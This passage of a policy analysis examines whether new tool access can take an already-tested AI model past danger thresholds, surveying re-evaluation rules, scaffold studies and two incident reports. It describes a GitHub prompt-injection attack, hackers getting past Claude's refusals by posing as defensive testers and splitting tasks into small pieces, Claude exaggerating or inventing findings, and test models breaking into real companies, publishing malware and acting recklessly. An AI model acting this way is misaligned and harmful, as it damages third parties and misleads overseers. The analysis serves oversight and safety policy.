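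A directory can pin definitions for its users, as OpenAI does, but then developers have to wait for approval. In *Clarification on MCP Server URL and Versioning During ChatGPT App Update Submission*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer reported a two-week wait under an earlier review process. Rechecking only what has changed keeps the work manageable, since Bharti counted about 39 changes a day to server descriptions across the registry's nearly 19,000 entries. Focusing on servers that have changed before would take less work but miss most new changes. Rechecking the top 5% by past changes would have caught only about 20% of the known servers whose descriptions changed next.

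A digital signature shows who released a server and whether anyone has altered it since. It could help users tell Postmark's real server from an impostor if they know whose signature to expect. But the developer of postmark-mcp published the bad version himself, so his signature on it would have been valid. Identity checks can also fail. GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Modelcontextprotocol/Registry package* describe a 2026 flaw in the MCP Registry's ownership check for container packages, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run. If the outside service that stored the package was limiting requests, the registry skipped the check and accepted the server.

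Narrow permissions work better against attacks like the one on GitHub. If the assistant can reach only the public repository, it has no private code to leak. Invariant Labs suggests a rule that allows one repository per session, which would have stopped its own attack when Claude tried to open a private repository. The rule would also prevent legitimate work across repositories, such as copying a fix from one project to another. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* describes another proposal, to show the assistant only text from people who already have permission to change the code. That would also hide useful bug reports written by anyone else. Narrow permissions help less against a hostile mail server, which can't work without permission to send email.

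User approval depends on the user reading each request. Claude's desktop app asked for confirmation before each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs noted that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop checking. To reduce the number of requests, Anthropic requires developers to put reading and writing in separate tools and label them, so that Claude can read without asking and ask only before making changes. If Claude could read without asking, the owner of the GitHub account might see only one request, to open a pull request, and would have to notice the private details in it. Approval would not have exposed the theft through postmark-mcp, because the server added the hidden recipient after the user had approved the email.

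## Rules on when added access requires a new evaluation

Reviews of third-party tools rarely test the tool while it is connected to a model. If anyone has to do that, it is usually the model's developer, and laws, codes of practice and the developer's own safety policy determine when. Nearly all of these rules call for tests around a new model's release, but they differ on what should happen when an existing model gains new access.

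In a hypothetical case, an AI company called Alder releases one of the most capable models on the market in January. In June it adds computer use to the model without training it further. In September Brook, a bookkeeping firm that is one of Alder's many customers, connects the model to an MCP server that can pay invoices from clients' bank accounts. The model can now move money, but its weights have not changed since Alder tested it in January.

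### Five possible triggers

Rules can tie a new test to any of five events:

- A new model. This covers Alder's release in January but neither of the later steps.
- A set increase in training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training. This also misses June and September, since neither step involved training.
- Elapsed time. A test every six months would catch both changes eventually, but perhaps long after people had started using them.
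- A new deployment, such as a new product or a wider release. This covers June if Alder launches computer use as a product.
- New affordances. This covers June, and September too if Alder finds out what Brook has done.

The earliest company policies used compute and elapsed time to decide when a model needed new tests. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms). It also called for tests every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tooling, so elapsed time was a rough substitute for measuring how much the tools around a model had improved.

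Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which took effect that October, kept the fourfold trigger but lengthened the interval to six months. Anthropic (2026) explains in its version history that it had finished one round of tests three days late and wanted to avoid rushed, lower-quality elicitation. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, set similar triggers at a sixfold increase in effective compute or three months of progress in fine-tuning. Anthropic has since replaced its 2024 triggers.

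*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes such policies as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

### The EU Code of Practice

The AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most advanced models on the market. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (July 2025) sets out one way to meet those duties. In a statement accompanying the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting describe the Code as voluntary and say they wrote the chapter for only about 5 to 15 providers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed the Code.

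The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can now demand information, evaluate models itself, order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers enforce the Act, not the Code. Following the Code doesn't conclusively prove compliance with the Act, and a provider that hasn't signed the Code can comply in another way.

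The safety chapter applies to model providers, not to those who build systems with the models, so it places no duties on Brook. Under recital (b), in the chapter's introductory text, providers' assessments should also cover how the surrounding system is built, "other software into which the model may be integrated", and the computing power available when the model runs, where providers can reasonably foresee these. Alder would struggle to argue that payment tools were unforeseeable in January, because developers had already published many of them.

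An appendix on elicitation more specifically requires providers to match the model's expected use in their evaluations, including equivalent tool access. They must consider integrations they plan for the model, and those they know people use with similar models unless they can rule out similar use of their own model. If Alder was already planning computer use in January, it should have tested the model with computer use then.

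The Code provides for two levels of testing after a model's release. Measure 1.2 requires "lighter-touch" evaluations, which can be automated, at suitable trigger points throughout the model's life. Providers may define these points by, for example, "time, training compute, development stages, user access, inference compute, and/or affordances". Because these are only examples, the provider can choose among them, but it must describe and justify its trigger points in its safety framework. Alder could therefore choose time and compute if it can justify leaving out affordances.

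Measure 7.6 is stricter. Before release, a provider has to send the Commission's AI Office a Model Report that explains why the model's systemic risks are acceptable. It must update that report if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that this justification has been "materially undermined", and it must repeat the full risk assessment, though it can reuse any parts that still apply. The examples of such grounds include:

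- a material change in the model's capabilities, propensities or affordances, for instance through more training or "access to additional tools";
- a material change in the model's "use and/or integrations into AI systems";
- a serious incident or near miss;
- one of the conditions that the provider itself listed in advance as ones that would invalidate its justification.

A provider that deliberately changes a model must finish the assessment and the update before putting the change on the market. Otherwise, it has a reasonable time after learning of the grounds for the update. The glossary counts "versions with access to different tools" as versions of the same model, which suggests that adding computer use is a deliberate change even though the weights stay the same. If the change is material, Alder would therefore have to finish its new assessment before the June launch.

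Brook's payments server comes under the later deadline, if it counts at all. One bookkeeping firm's connection is unlikely to be a material change in how people use the model. If thousands of firms made similar connections, the change could well be material, though no single connection would determine when Alder had to act.

The Code also has a time-based trigger. Providers must update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, unless the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances haven't changed, a more capable model is less than a month away, or the model qualifies as similarly safe to one already assessed. If Alder updated its report in June, the next update would be due by December and could take payment tools into account.

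All these duties concern systemic risks. The Code requires every provider to assess four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. If an attacker used prompt injection to steal from Brook's clients, the loss would be serious but probably not systemic. Access to payments matters more under the Code if it makes a systemic risk more likely, for example by letting a model that has escaped human control pay for its own servers.

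### Company policies in late 2026

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. Reporting under the policy mainly follows a schedule. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report covering all its publicly deployed models, such as the August 2026 *Risk Report*. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed. The policy's section on timing does not list new tools as a trigger.

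A report covers the models deployed on a cutoff date up to 30 days before publication. If Alder followed this policy and launched computer use just after one report's cutoff date, the following report might not appear for about seven months. The policy also does not require a report to examine each new tool, although Anthropic has to discuss any factors material to its risk analysis.

One of Anthropic's thresholds, for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, depends partly on access. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily and that have "extensive access to sensitive assets", along with a moderate ability to act on their own and to deceive. An unchanged model could cross this threshold if its users gave it enough access. If Anthropic determines that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks of this kind than those already analysed, it must publish an analysis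 within 30 days. Wider access could lead to that finding, but someone has to notice the greater risk before the 30 days begin.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) comes closer to an explicit trigger for new access. It covers new and updated deployments that could plausibly reach a danger threshold whose risks OpenAI hasn't already addressed. One example is a significant change in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, such as a major new feature, if the change means earlier reports no longer reasonably apply. Adding computer use could qualify, but a customer connecting the model to a payments server probably wouldn't, because OpenAI wouldn't have changed the deployment.

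Two of the framework's Critical thresholds also refer to tools. In cybersecurity, one route to Critical is a "tool-augmented model" that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. In biology, one route is a model that people can connect to equipment to carry out the whole process of making a biological threat. To apply these thresholds, evaluators must consider what the model could do with suitable tools, even if no customer has connected them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* applied the cybersecurity threshold in this way on 1 September 2026.

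Constantin (2026) reported on 18 August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was revising the Preparedness Framework. In May, OpenAI had added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to explain how its practices meet the EU Code and SB 53, but the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation. Under the second document, risk assessment "may take place" throughout a model's life, including after deployment, which allows a new test in June or September but doesn't require one. Its definition of loss of control includes autonomous conduct by a model that would be theft if a person did it, so a payments tool is at least relevant to a risk that OpenAI assesses.

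Google DeepMind has moved away from using fixed multiples of compute to decide when a model needs a new evaluation. The third version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, calls for a risk assessment before a new frontier model's first external deployment. Later versions of the model need another if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. Whether adding computer use counts as a new capability depends on how the term is defined. Under Harding and Sharadin's definition, a model that could already operate a computer gains no new capability when its developer gives it access to one. Access does add a capability if the term applies to the whole system, including the model's tools.

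### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments in the report.

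The law doesn't define "substantially modified". It requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they decide when a modification is substantial enough to require a new report. Alder therefore writes the test for whether adding computer use counts. It must follow the framework it publishes, but it could choose a criterion based entirely on training.

SB 53 sets a lower threshold for catastrophic harm than OpenAI's framework does. The law's threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. OpenAI's is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Fraud through one firm's payments server would normally fall far below both.

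### From January to September

The table shows how each set of rules applies to the invented case. Each of the three company policies is treated as if Alder had adopted it.

| Rules | January: Alder releases the model | June: Alder adds computer use | September: Brook connects payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Alder completes a full risk assessment and a Model Report | Alder reassesses before launch if the change is material | Alder reassesses within a reasonable time if it learns of a material change; Brook has no duty under the chapter |
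| SB 53 | Alder publishes a transparency report | Alder publishes another if its own criteria make the change substantial | No new report from either company |
| Anthropic's policy | Alder publishes an analysis if the model is significantly more capable than earlier ones | Alder waits for its next Risk Report | Alder waits for its next Risk Report |
| OpenAI's framework | Alder tests the model before release | Alder tests again if earlier reports no longer apply | Probably nothing |
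| Google DeepMind's framework | Alder assesses the model before release | Alder reassesses if it regards computer use as a meaningful new capability | Probably nothing |

Most of the rules would be easier to apply if Alder had trained the model further in June, because that would have produced a new version. The rules are hardest to apply when only access changes.

None of these rules requires Brook to test the model, although Brook is the only company that knows exactly what the payments server can do and which accounts it can reach. Brook may have duties under its contract with Alder and under other laws, such as those on payments and data protection, but those duties concern Brook's service, not the model's dangerous capabilities.

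### For and against triggers based on access

The main argument for access-based triggers is that they catch changes other triggers miss. A company can turn a chat assistant into an agent that operates computers without using more training compute, so a trigger based on training compute would miss the change. A rule based only on the calendar may leave the new product untested for months. At the rate AISI measured, the number of public tools would grow more than fivefold in six months.

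The June step is also easy to regulate. Alder decides when to launch computer use and can test the software before anyone else has it. If a test is required at that point, Alder has to spend some time on it but doesn't have to watch its customers. The Code's deadline for deliberate changes follows this logic.

Outsiders' tools are much harder to cover. The Code suggests that at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations. At its summer growth rate, the official MCP Registry would gain about 5,460 servers in those four weeks. A rule requiring a full evaluation for each tool would be impossible to follow, and even a less demanding rule could use up time that evaluators need for careful work. Anthropic lengthened its testing interval in 2024 because a three-month cycle already seemed likely to produce rushed results.

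Repeated testing can be risky when it involves real access. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* lists the Hugging Face incident, a security breach linked to a model evaluation, among the developments that led the company to strengthen its safeguards. An evaluator can replace a real bank with a simulated one, but then has to show that the model behaves the same way in both.

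If Alder hosts the model, it can see some of what outsiders connect, because it receives the tools' descriptions, as with any function call. It could detect that many customers had started connecting payment tools, though its privacy promises might limit what it could record. The objection that Alder can't see what outsiders connect is fully true only of a model that customers run on their own hardware.

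A duty that begins when a provider learns of a change gives the provider a reason not to look for changes. The Code partly addresses this by requiring providers to monitor their models after release and collect information about affordances. Its suggested methods include watching software repositories and analysing logs in ways that protect privacy. But its separate requirement to document how a model fits into AI systems covers only what the provider knows about.

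These are strong objections to testing every tool, but they apply much less to testing each new kind of access. Alder could run a new evaluation when customers begin to use the model widely for payments, and again when they connect it to laboratory equipment or industrial controls. The fourth ground in Measure 7.6 already offers a way to do this. In January, Alder could list widespread access to payments as a condition that would invalidate its safety justification. It would have to update the report once that happened, without arguing about whether the change was material.

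### Monitoring the tools instead

Governments could also monitor the tools themselves. AISI presented its count of MCP tools as a way for governments to extend oversight beyond models' outputs. If payment tools were spreading, a regulator tracking such data could ask the developers of the main models whether their evaluations covered those tools. One public count could serve every developer, and it would include tools for models whose weights anyone can download.

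The census could show that a payments server exists, but not that Brook uses it. The host application that makes the connection has that information, and sometimes the model's maker or the bank does too. Each could act on it without testing the model. For example, the host could require approval for every payment, and the bank could limit how much an automated client may transfer in a day. These limits work whichever model Brook uses, even after Alder replaces the model with a stronger one. The Code encourages some work in this area by listing "specialised communication protocols" and "incident monitoring tools" for AI agents among its examples of safety measures.

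Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring of its models has a compute overhead of about 20%. Counting tools in public catalogues would take far less compute, but it would miss private servers and reveal little about how people use the public ones. Monitoring tool calls more closely would reveal much more, but it would also expose confidential details about users' mail, money and work.

Tool monitoring might also fail to show when Alder's model gained the ability to make payments. From June, Brook could have logged in to its bank's website and let the model make transfers by clicking through the forms. No registry would have recorded a new tool, and the bank might have seen only an ordinary customer session. An evaluation of computer use in June should therefore include a simulated bank account, even if nobody at Alder expects a payments server in September.

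## Whether added tools can take a tested model past a danger threshold

Suppose Alder had tested its model in January without a simulated bank account and judged it to be below every danger threshold. Brook connects the payments server in September, and nobody tests the model again. The worry about this gap rests on four premises:

1. Evaluators judged a model to be below a danger threshold in its tested configuration.
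2. The model's access then grew.
3. The harm a model can do depends on its access as well as its ability.
4. Nobody tested the model with the wider access.

If all four are true, the model may have crossed the threshold without anyone noticing.

Whether an added tool can take a tested model past a danger threshold depends on how the threshold is worded. Anthropic has a threshold for systems with access to sensitive assets, and an unchanged model can cross it by gaining new access. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity already assumes suitable tools, so a tool added after release could only reveal that the model was past the threshold when it was tested and that the test missed it. Monitoring access would help with the first kind of threshold, and better tests before release would help with the second.

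The argument concerns models that passed their tests, including older and smaller ones that people still use. It doesn't apply to GPT-6 Astra in cybersecurity, because OpenAI already rates the model Critical in that area.

### Tests that already assume generous tools

Premise 1 is less worrying if the tested configuration included powerful generic tools, because these can substitute for much of what people attach later. Evaluators can also leave a margin for error. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) recommends testing with the best enhancements available and applying safeguards before a model reaches the level considered dangerous. It cites Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of its attempts, and a threshold as reached if the model passed half the tasks.

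The margin between a model's test results and a danger threshold may need to be large. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a forecasting study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark, with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot. Evaluators who used only the weaker setup would have measured about half the score the model reached with the stronger one. Safety evaluators usually try harder than that, but they can't test scaffolds that haven't been invented yet.

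Newer models can also improve the performance of older ones. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) tested scaffolds that AI models wrote for GPT-5.4-mini. Writing its own scaffold raised the model's accuracy by 17 to 22 percentage points, but the largest gains required a scaffold written by a stronger model. The best scaffold available for a model can therefore improve after the model is evaluated, even if the model itself doesn't change.

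### New models every few months

Access to tools has clearly grown, but this matters for a particular model only while people still use that model. The largest developers release new models every few months and test them with the kinds of tools then in use. If everyone switched to the newest model as soon as it came out, people wouldn't use any model for long with tools that its evaluators couldn't have known about.

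In practice, some people keep using older models. OpenAI kept the March 2023 version of GPT-4 available until at least June 2024, about 15 months after its release. Over a slightly shorter period, from January 2025 to February 2026, AISI counted a 36-fold increase in public MCP tools. Many of those tools duplicated others, so the number of different kinds of access grew far less. But a test run in January 2025 would have predated several of the browser agents and MCP's support for remote servers.

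Frequent testing also depends on frequent releases. Anthropic now supports a coordinated slowing of frontier AI development so that safety research can keep up. Slower releases would give evaluators more time with each new model, but older models would stay in use longer while the tools around them changed. A developer could avoid long gaps between tests by retesting its existing models on a schedule.

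### How much tools improve a model

Premise 3 is clearly true of some harms, since a model can't empty a bank account without access to it. It is harder to say how much tools help a model with tasks that require skill.

Davidson and colleagues reviewed published results for many ways of improving a model after its main training, including tools, prompts and scaffolds. To compare them, they estimated each one's compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to increase to match the improvement. Suppose a model trained with compute *C* scores 40% alone and 55% with a search tool. If scoring 55% without the tool would take training compute *C′*, the gain is *C′* ÷ *C*.

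One of their examples is Toolformer, a small language model that researchers trained to use a calculator, a question-answering system, a search engine, a translator and a calendar. It beat the much larger GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3's training took about 3.1 × 10²³ computing operations and Toolformer's about 1.5 × 10²², so the gain on those tests was at least

(3.1 × 10²³) ÷ (1.5 × 10²²) ≈ 21.

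On translation, Toolformer showed no significant improvement, even though it had a translator.

Most of the improvements in the survey had a gain above five on at least one benchmark. Anthropic's first safety policy required new tests after a fourfold increase in effective compute, so a single improvement could raise some scores more than a training run large enough to require new tests. But extra training improves a model at many things, while a calculator helps only with arithmetic. A very large gain can also mean only that extra training hardly helps on that benchmark. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments themselves, and they warn that researchers may choose benchmarks that make their methods look good.

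The figures for tools also combine the effects of access and training. Toolformer was fine-tuned to use its tools, which took only about 0.1% of its original training compute but changed its weights. For WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 with a web browser, the estimated gain of 13 comes from comparing versions trained on more and fewer examples of browsing, so it measures the benefit of extra training with a browser rather than of having one.

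*OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) separated the two better by leaving the models unchanged. Each model attempted OSWorld's tasks with only the screen, mouse and keyboard, then again with 158 MCP tools as well. The table shows the share of tasks completed within 50 steps, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Screen control only | With MCP tools | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.3% | 27.2% | 13.9 |
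| o3 | 12.8% | 25.2% | 12.4 |
| Qwen3-VL | 33.8% | 39.1% | 5.3 |
| Seed1.5-VL | 34.0% | 38.4% | 4.4 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 40.1% | 43.3% | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 13.9% | 14.8% | 0.9 |

With the added tools, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 roughly doubled their scores. Qwen2.5-VL started at almost the same level but gained less than a point, and it needed more steps than without them. Most likely, Gemini and o3 could already plan many of the tasks but had trouble operating the screen, which the tools let them avoid. Qwen2.5-VL apparently lacked something the tools couldn't supply.

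Other tools might have helped less than these. Jia and colleagues created 72 of their original candidate tools by having o3 write programs to solve OSWorld tasks and turning the ones that worked into tools. They then removed tools that suited only one task, but the rest may still have fitted the benchmark unusually well.

Extra tools can also lower an agent's performance. In a 15-step version of the test, Gemini completed 20.5% of tasks when it saw only the tools for the program it was using, and 15.5% when it saw all 158. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) lists a case in which cutting an agent's tools from 15 to two raised its success rate from 80% to 100%. In *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (2026), a program improved a coding agent's scaffold. The resulting agent solved 22.2% of new tasks, but only 9.3% when the researchers had installed a duplicate-code finder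 at the start. The tool had taken up effort that would otherwise have gone into better working habits.

Stronger models often gain less from a better scaffold. *Beyond the Model* (2026) reports that replacing a minimal scaffold with a fuller one raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on SWE-bench Verified by 9.6 points and Claude 4 Sonnet's by 4.1. In *RoadmapBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6's score differed by only 0.9 points between two scaffolds, while weaker models' scores differed by 3 to 10. There are exceptions. Grok 4 gained 14 to 16 points on SWE-bench Verified from a scaffold made by its developer, xAI, and *Mingbird* (2026) cites differences of up to 28 points for a single model on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants.

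A scaffold can matter even if the score stays the same. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 1.3 million in another. Someone paying by the token could use the second scaffold to complete twice as many tasks, whether repairs or attacks, for the same money.

### Reach and skill

Two papers from 2026 partly support the objection that tools widen what a model can access rather than making it more skilled. This objection is close to Anthropic's view in 2024 that computer use mainly lowered a barrier. *How Much Do Structural Tools Help Small Coding Agents?* measured how accurately models found the relevant part of a software project. Tools that showed the structure of the code raised the score of a model with 4 billion parameters from 0.114 to 0.214, but a model with 32 billion parameters scored 0.289 without them. *With Tools or Because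 of Tools?* found that two agents that work with images could have solved 93.2% and 96.0% of the problems they solved with tools without using them.

Upgrading the model can have a much larger effect than improving its scaffold. According to the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4 in the same scaffold raised the SWE-bench Verified score from 49.0% to 73.2%. Giving Claude Opus 4.5 a much richer scaffold raised its score only from 76.8% to 77.6%.

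Some research, however, suggests that tools can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. In *Enabling Extensible Embodied Capabilities with Tools* (2026), Qwen2.5-32B scored 0.81 with tools on a simulated navigation benchmark, while the far stronger GPT-5 scored 0.57 without them. The tools helped with perception and planning, which are themselves skills.

Whether a tool adds skill probably depends on what it contains. A tool that fetches a file only extends what the model can access, whereas one that plans a route or cracks a password contains expertise, so the model only has to call it at the right time and interpret the result. Some tools also make a new kind of task possible. Davidson and colleagues describe a GPT-4 agent that searched the web, read equipment manuals, controlled a liquid-handling robot and synthesised several substances. They don't give a compute-equivalent gain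 for this, because no amount of extra training would let a model move liquids by itself.

Many harms require little skill. A model that obeys an injected instruction to delete a mailbox needs only permission to delete mail. For thresholds that involve rare expertise, such as making a biological weapon, access to new tools matters most when the model already has nearly everything else it needs.

### The espionage campaign disclosed in November 2025

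In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that hackers were using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

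The hackers relied mostly on standard open-source security programs, such as network scanners and password crackers. They built a framework around MCP servers that let Claude run commands on remote machines, operate a browser, analyse code and check whether an attack had worked. Anthropic describes this as "integration rather than novel capabilities".

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scanning a network to attacking it. In one typical sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding a vulnerability, writing code to exploit it and exploring the system it had entered. The human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

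Claude also often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them. For example, it reported credentials that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery. This slowed the hackers down because they had to check Claude's results, and Anthropic considers it an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Some security specialists doubted Anthropic's account. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* quotes Dan Tentler, the founder of Phobos Group, who refused to believe attackers could get models to do things nobody else could. The Stack reports a complaint that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces defenders use to check whether the same attackers have been in their systems. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator alarmed by the report that people seeking regulatory capture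 were manipulating him.

The criticism about missing indicators is the strongest of these, because outsiders can't check the 80 to 90% figure without Anthropic's logs. Tentler's doubt is weak evidence about later models such as GPT-6 Astra.

If Anthropic's account is broadly right, the campaign is good evidence for premise 3. A model that can run a network scanner against many targets at once is much more useful to a hacker than one that can only explain how a scanner works. The campaign is weaker evidence for premise 4, because Claude Code could run commands without the hackers' MCP servers, and evaluators were already testing models with a command line and common hacking tools, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT agent.

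The hackers also got around Claude's refusals by saying they worked for security companies doing defensive tests and by dividing the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate on its own. A test that gave Claude the same tools but an openly malicious request could have produced a refusal and so missed the danger.

### Internet access in the 2026 cybersecurity tests

During Anthropic's tests in 2026, Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. The models were attempting capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve hidden information. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration in an environment built by Irregular, an outside evaluation company, had left internet access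 available.

Anthropic found three incidents when it reviewed 141,006 test runs in July, and a fourth in August. Together they involved seven runs:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company in four runs because it shared a name with the fictional target. The model copied user data in bulk and deleted records. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library of Python packages. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database.
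- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it realised that the company was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

In the first three incidents, the models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. The same actions would have harmed nobody in a sealed network, so the harm came from access, not a new skill. These incidents are stronger evidence for premise 3 than the espionage campaign, because no human attacker was guiding the models.

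The incidents also bear on premise 4. A small change in a model's surroundings can affect its behaviour more than its ability, so the difference of 0.9 points for Claude Opus 4.6, which measures ability, doesn't show that an untested configuration will usually behave like a tested one. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested whether four models followed a bank's rules of conduct in five scaffolds. Averaged over the models, compliance ranged from 87.3% to 92.1% across the scaffolds. But one Qwen model was the most compliant of the four in a scaffold with a reviewer, at 93.6%, and the least compliant when it had to search for the rules, at 82.1%. With 156 cases for each combination of model and scaffold, the evidence that scaffolds affect models differently was suggestive rather than conclusive.

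Anthropic found a similar sensitivity when it investigated an incident involving Mythos 5. Researchers showed separate copies of the model the outputs it had received during the incident, one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified only about 1% as real. The researchers also replayed parts of the run with a reminder to attack only the systems named in the task. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it read, but only 40% of the time when three of its own turns followed the reminder.

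Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. After this investigation, it concluded that the models had also interpreted evidence with bias and acted recklessly. Its tests before release hadn't revealed behaviour this severe. None had given a model both a task with no permitted solution and mixed signs of whether the setting was real.

These models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released products. The company found that Claude Fable 5's safeguards would have blocked the first three incidents, so the tests don't show that an ordinary customer could have caused the same harm. The tests also don't follow the numbered argument exactly, because the models already had the access during testing rather than gaining it after approval. The evaluators left that access out of their description of the tested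 configuration.

Correcting that description wouldn't have made the models safe. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in a separate test, and the model again took unauthorised actions. In Anthropic's simulation of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

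The incidents also make the "without anyone noticing" part more plausible. Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and data. The two affected companies that Anthropic initially reached hadn't detected the intrusions. The incident with Claude Opus 4.6 went unnoticed for about seven months.

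### From serious harm to catastrophe

The two cases show that models with enough access can cause, or help cause, serious harms such as stolen data, deleted records and intrusions into government agencies. On the published evidence, neither case came close to SB 53's threshold for catastrophic harm from a single incident, or to OpenAI's higher threshold.

The argument extends from these cases to catastrophe only if access is all that keeps a model from causing harm on that scale. The espionage campaign isn't an example, because the well-resourced hackers behind it could already choose targets and plan attacks. Claude mainly let them attack more targets with less human work. That could add up to enormous damage over many campaigns, but a threshold based on a single incident wouldn't count the total.

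Tools that contain expertise or act on the physical world could more plausibly take a model past a danger threshold, and OpenAI's Critical threshold in biology takes such tools into account. A model might have the knowledge and planning ability to make a biological weapon but pose little risk of making one until someone connects it to a suitable laboratory. In White's early test of GPT-4, added tools helped the model with one part of such a process, finding a company to make a possible nerve agent. Davidson and colleagues warned in 2023 that improved versions of the robotic chemistry agent could become useful for making weapons.

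No published case shows a model passing a test for catastrophic risk and then crossing the danger threshold because of a new tool. This is only modestly reassuring, since developers publish few tests of individual integrations. A model could cross a threshold without anyone noticing if no catastrophe followed.

### When withdrawing access comes too late

A developer that hosts its model can respond after release by banning an account, disabling a tool or withdrawing the model. Davidson and colleagues mention this reversible access as an alternative to releasing the weights of highly dangerous models. If Alder discovers in October that its model is stealing from Brook's clients, it can block any further payments by the model the same day.

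Withdrawal prevents lasting harm only if

time to detect the problem + time to respond < time until the harm becomes irreversible.

The two cases show how hard this can be. In one example from the espionage campaign, Claude took two to six hours to copy a database and sort its contents. Anthropic needed ten days to work out the full extent of the operation, though it banned accounts as it found them. PyPI removed Mythos 5's malicious package within about an hour, but 15 systems had already installed it.

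How much withdrawal helps also depends on what the model has already done.

| What the model has done | What remains after it loses access |
|---|---|
| Paid money to the wrong person | The loss, unless the bank or the recipient returns the money; a cryptocurrency transfer may be impossible to reverse |
| Deleted records | The loss of anything without a backup |
| Copied private data | Every copy, including those that the thief has passed on |
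| Created a hidden user account | A way in for anyone who has the password |
| Published malicious software | The copies that people have already installed |

During the database theft in the espionage campaign, Claude created at least one hidden account. Anthropic also found evidence that the hackers gave other teams lasting access. Anthropic banned the hackers from Claude, but that didn't remove them from their victims' networks.

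Some of these harms are easier to make reversible than others. A bank can hold a large payment for a day, and a company can keep backups that the model can't delete. Neither method works for private data, because the owner can't recall a copy once it has been sent out. Such leaks have to be prevented by limiting the model's access to the data or its ability to send it.

Companies regularly withdraw access. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers malicious uses of Claude that it stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, fraud, surveillance and influence operations. The cases show that a developer can find and stop misuse of a hosted model, but not how much misuse it missed.

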